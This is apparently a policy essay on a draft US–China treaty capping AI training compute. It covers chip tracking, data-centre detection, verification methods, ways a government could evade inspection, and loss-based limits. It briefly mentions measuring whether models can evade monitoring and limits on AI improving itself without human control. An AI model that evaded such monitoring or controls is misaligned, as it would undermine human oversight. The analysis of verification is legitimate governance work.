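The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Under the draft, anyone could freely carry out runs of fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open its code and data to reviewers, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, and so would using more than 10²³ operations to train an older model further.

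These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train better ones. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they set the limits well below the level where they expect danger. They admit that the United States would give up its lead.

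The draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared building. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, but could move them only with permission and destroy them only in front of a witness.

The strictest rules are on research. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside former AI companies. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. Courts have never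 settled whether that is constitutional.

The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body under it would run the registers and inspections. A government that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each one by consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries' intelligence agencies run their own checks, using everything the technical body collects.

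Members would normally respond to serious violations with sanctions first, but could sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite strikes on Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb a data centre in China or the United States, which both have them, would be much less believable.

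A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to do that during a quarrel bad enough to make it leave.

### How long a secret training run would take

The time a run takes depends on its size and on the chips:

t = C / (N × s × u),

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, s the operations each chip can do per second, and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with numbers stored in 16 bits. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 of them need 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds to reach the draft's limit, which is about 29 days.

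Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed. Together, these assumptions cut the time by more than half. The table gives both results and their judgement of how hard each site would be to find.

| H100s | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 50% utilisation | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Probably fairly easy |
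| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 290 days | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Difficult |

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest site that inspectors must be able to find. If they take a year to discover a secret project, about 80 chips could finish an illegal training run before then, or about 32 under the faster assumptions. A hundred H100s draw roughly 70 kilowatts before cooling and would fit in an ordinary office building, where satellites would not detect them.

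But a run slightly over the limit would not be a disaster, since dozens of existing models are over it already. If a dangerous model needs a hundred times the limit, or 10²⁶ operations, training it at 40 percent utilisation would take about eight years on 1,000 chips and 290 days on 10,000. Inspectors who reliably found the sites with 10,000 chips, and most of those with 1,000, would therefore provide fairly good protection. This is the main advantage of setting the limit so low, though it lasts only as long as training methods don't improve much.

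### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a data centre did the work it declared, that this work follows the rules, that the data centre did no other work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so they have to do all four well.

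Inspectors would start counting chips at the factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its destruction and check a random sample along the way. This tracking would reveal the location and size of a country's data centres, which could help a rival choose targets in a war. Baker and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow accepted a similar risk when they exchanged the locations of nuclear bases.

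Tracking new chips looks feasible with existing methods, though it would be harder in China's growing chip industry. Taiwan would also have to take part without Beijing having to treat it as a state. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

Old chips are a bigger problem. Inspectors would find most of them through sales records, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors lost track of even one in every thousand of those, training on the missing chips could exceed the draft's limit in two or three weeks.

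Satellites can find large data centres by their substations, transmission lines and heat. Satellite monitoring works now and reveals little that governments can't already see. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, because these use enough electricity to disguise a data centre. Satellites are much worse at measuring what is inside a site. Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times its lowest. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a determined government could build underground or spread its chips over many small sites.

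### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would need to determine whether a declared data centre was running an old model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. They would have the owner declare every large job, with its code, its data and the model it produced, and then test whether the declaration was true. This would expose a company's most valuable secrets, including the weights of its models.

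Baker and colleagues suggest a way to test the declarations without the company handing these over. The inspectors would supply and guard a small set of computers, so they could trust the results. The company's guards would control the room around the computers, so that nothing could leave except a short answer such as "complies". If this worked, it would do much to solve the monitoring trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

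The inspectors would still need evidence from the data centre itself, and there are three main ways to get it.

Security features inside AI chips could sign a tamper-proof record of each job. This would give inspectors the most complete information, but American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's chips and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's. In 2024, researchers and the companies themselves found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, but neither side was trying to cheat the other.

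Inspectors could fit existing data centres with **devices that record traffic between chips** and compare a random sample of the traffic with the declared jobs. Both governments would have to examine the devices for hidden spying tools. Recording all the traffic would probably mean redesigning the equipment that connects the chips.

Inspectors could check a declared run by combining reruns with power meters. They would repeat random pieces of the run on their own computers and see whether they got roughly the same result. If 5 percent of the pieces were false, rerunning 60 would catch at least one about 95 percent of the time, unless the company had found a way to fake the results. The meters would show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the electricity the site used. But if the readings could be off by 1 percent, the owner of a site as large as Horinger could hide the work of about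 800 H100s, enough to exceed the draft's limit in five weeks. A large declared site may therefore be a better place to cheat than a small secret one.

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues thought a government could probably defeat all three methods until researchers made substantial progress. They also designed the methods to catch thousands of chips working for months. Two thousand H100s running for three months would do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the draft's limit, so a smaller training run could break the limit without being caught.

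A cruder method needs almost no access to secrets. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could therefore have the owner connect the chips with slow cables, so that the chips could run old models but not train large new ones. The draft's fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

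An inspection is a good way to confirm that a building houses a large data centre, because the racks and cooling equipment are easy to recognise from inside. It won't show what the chips were used for in the past. Visitors might learn about a site's layout or security, so Baker and colleagues would have the host's staff escort them, as governments already do in nuclear inspections. An AI inspection could still expose more than one under the INF Treaty, whose inspectors could look inside a missile canister without learning how to build the missile, because an AI inspector would often be standing next to a copy of the model.

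Whistleblowing also requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see what their company has declared and then meet inspectors regularly, in person and in private. Inspectors would ask only about agreed subjects, to limit what else employees reveal. They could also interview staff who had not volunteered anything and look for contradictions. Scher and colleagues would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

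The chance that someone reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 percent. With only 30 people, it would be 26 percent. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. This is probably easier in China than in the United States. A secret project may also need fewer people each year as AI takes over more of the work.

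Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission, and American and Chinese agencies would do so. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But an agency may be unable to prove what it knows without revealing how it found out. Hackers who check for secret training could also steal the models they find.

Each of these methods is weak alone, but they are stronger together. A government that sabotaged the meters, for example, would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. But the methods ready in 2025 were mostly good for finding large sites, and those that would show what the chips were being used for still needed years of work.

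### Better algorithms, faster research and open defiance

The usual objection to a limit on operations is that training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and 100 hidden chips could then train it in 290 days.

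The draft therefore restricts research, which would slow the decline. These restrictions are the hardest part to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a better method. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only hundreds are critical, so watching most of them may be possible. The technical body would also test newly trained models and lower the limits if the models turned out more capable than expected. Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit to last, and suggest using the time it gives to prepare defences.

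AI that can do research makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough to speed up the path to superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption has not held up well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between early 2024 and late 2025, and most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. If algorithms also improved at twice the old rate, the four years would shrink to about two. Inspectors would also have to check what existing models were working on, since a data centre could use permitted models to do forbidden research.

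METR's review is also a small example of how hard that would be. Anthropic had invited in METR, an independent evaluator, yet redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, and a Chinese inspector would presumably see less.

A second objection is that even a small lead might be decisive, so a country could cheat and win before anyone punished it. Scher and colleagues reply that the limit stops everyone far short of superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. This argument works better against secret cheating than open defiance, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the computing power of more than a million H100s. If all of it could be used to train one model at 40 percent utilisation, the training run would pass 10²⁴ operations in under an hour and reach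 10²⁶ in about two and a half days. The draft gives a government five days just to explain itself when another member complains.

Destroying the chips would solve this, since rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more, but the world would lose all the ordinary uses of AI. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's data centres, though both militaries would dislike that. Without such measures, each side's main protection would be its ability to start racing too, which would reassure Beijing less than Washington because China has less compute.

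Other countries might also refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint US–China pause might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The two powers could slow others down by withholding chips, because so few companies can make them, and could reward members with access to AI. This objection seems less serious than the rest, at least for the first few years, because a country without its own chip industry would struggle to build a frontier data centre if Washington and Beijing both opposed it.

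### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that better algorithms would not erode in the same way. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity.

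Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, similarly called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step.

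Davidmanheim objects that companies split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its loss per token is about 0.69, though the second model predicts the word no better. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to a shared limit. Measuring loss per character would largely fix this, provided everyone used the same text and nobody had trained on it.

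Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, the first is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which they practise tasks and what works is reinforced. The second is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

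The first drawback shows up clearly in figures for OpenAI's models. The right-hand column is an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 on the index even though their losses were almost equal. Anthropic would therefore combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

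A treaty could limit both training operations and loss. The draft's cap on operations includes those used for reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would not cover. A limit on loss would still apply if a new algorithm let developers train models with far fewer operations. But inspectors can test loss only on models they know about, so Washington and Beijing would still have to count chips and look for hidden data centres.

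### Whether the companies' calls help

Leading American AI companies now ask for some limits, which matters because American companies usually resist them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in November. They include outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is far shorter than a halt lasting decades, which he opposes.

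Company reporting and outside audits could make a bilateral limit easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and verify such figures. They would learn which records an inspector needs and which a company can safely withhold. Outside audits would also partly meet CCTV's condition that any rules apply equally to American companies.

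The calls do less to solve the bargaining problem. If American companies slow down alone, China gains time to catch up and has less reason to offer anything in return. Beijing may also suspect that the companies want to protect their lead. And the companies cannot commit the US government, for which Bessent has already ruled out a pause.

China's public statements leave its position on such limits unclear. Xi's calls to keep AI under human control don't commit China to training smaller models or waiting longer between them. Baker and colleagues describe the Chinese government backing away from stricter safety proposals before 2025, amid arguments that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". American lawmakers were retreating at about the same time for fear of losing to China. Fear of the other side drove much of this retreat in both governments, and better verification might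 reduce that fear.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept their draft all at once. Their first stage is a joint declaration by the two leaders that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The second stage adds a secure channel between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most powerful systems, and advance notice of very large training runs. Trump and Xi have agreed on a channel but not on the reports or the advance notice.

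Advance notice of large training runs would be a sensible next step. It would not limit training, and it would reveal only that a company was about to start a large run, which rivals can often guess. Each government could check fairly easily whether the other was telling the truth by comparing the notices with satellite images and its own intelligence.
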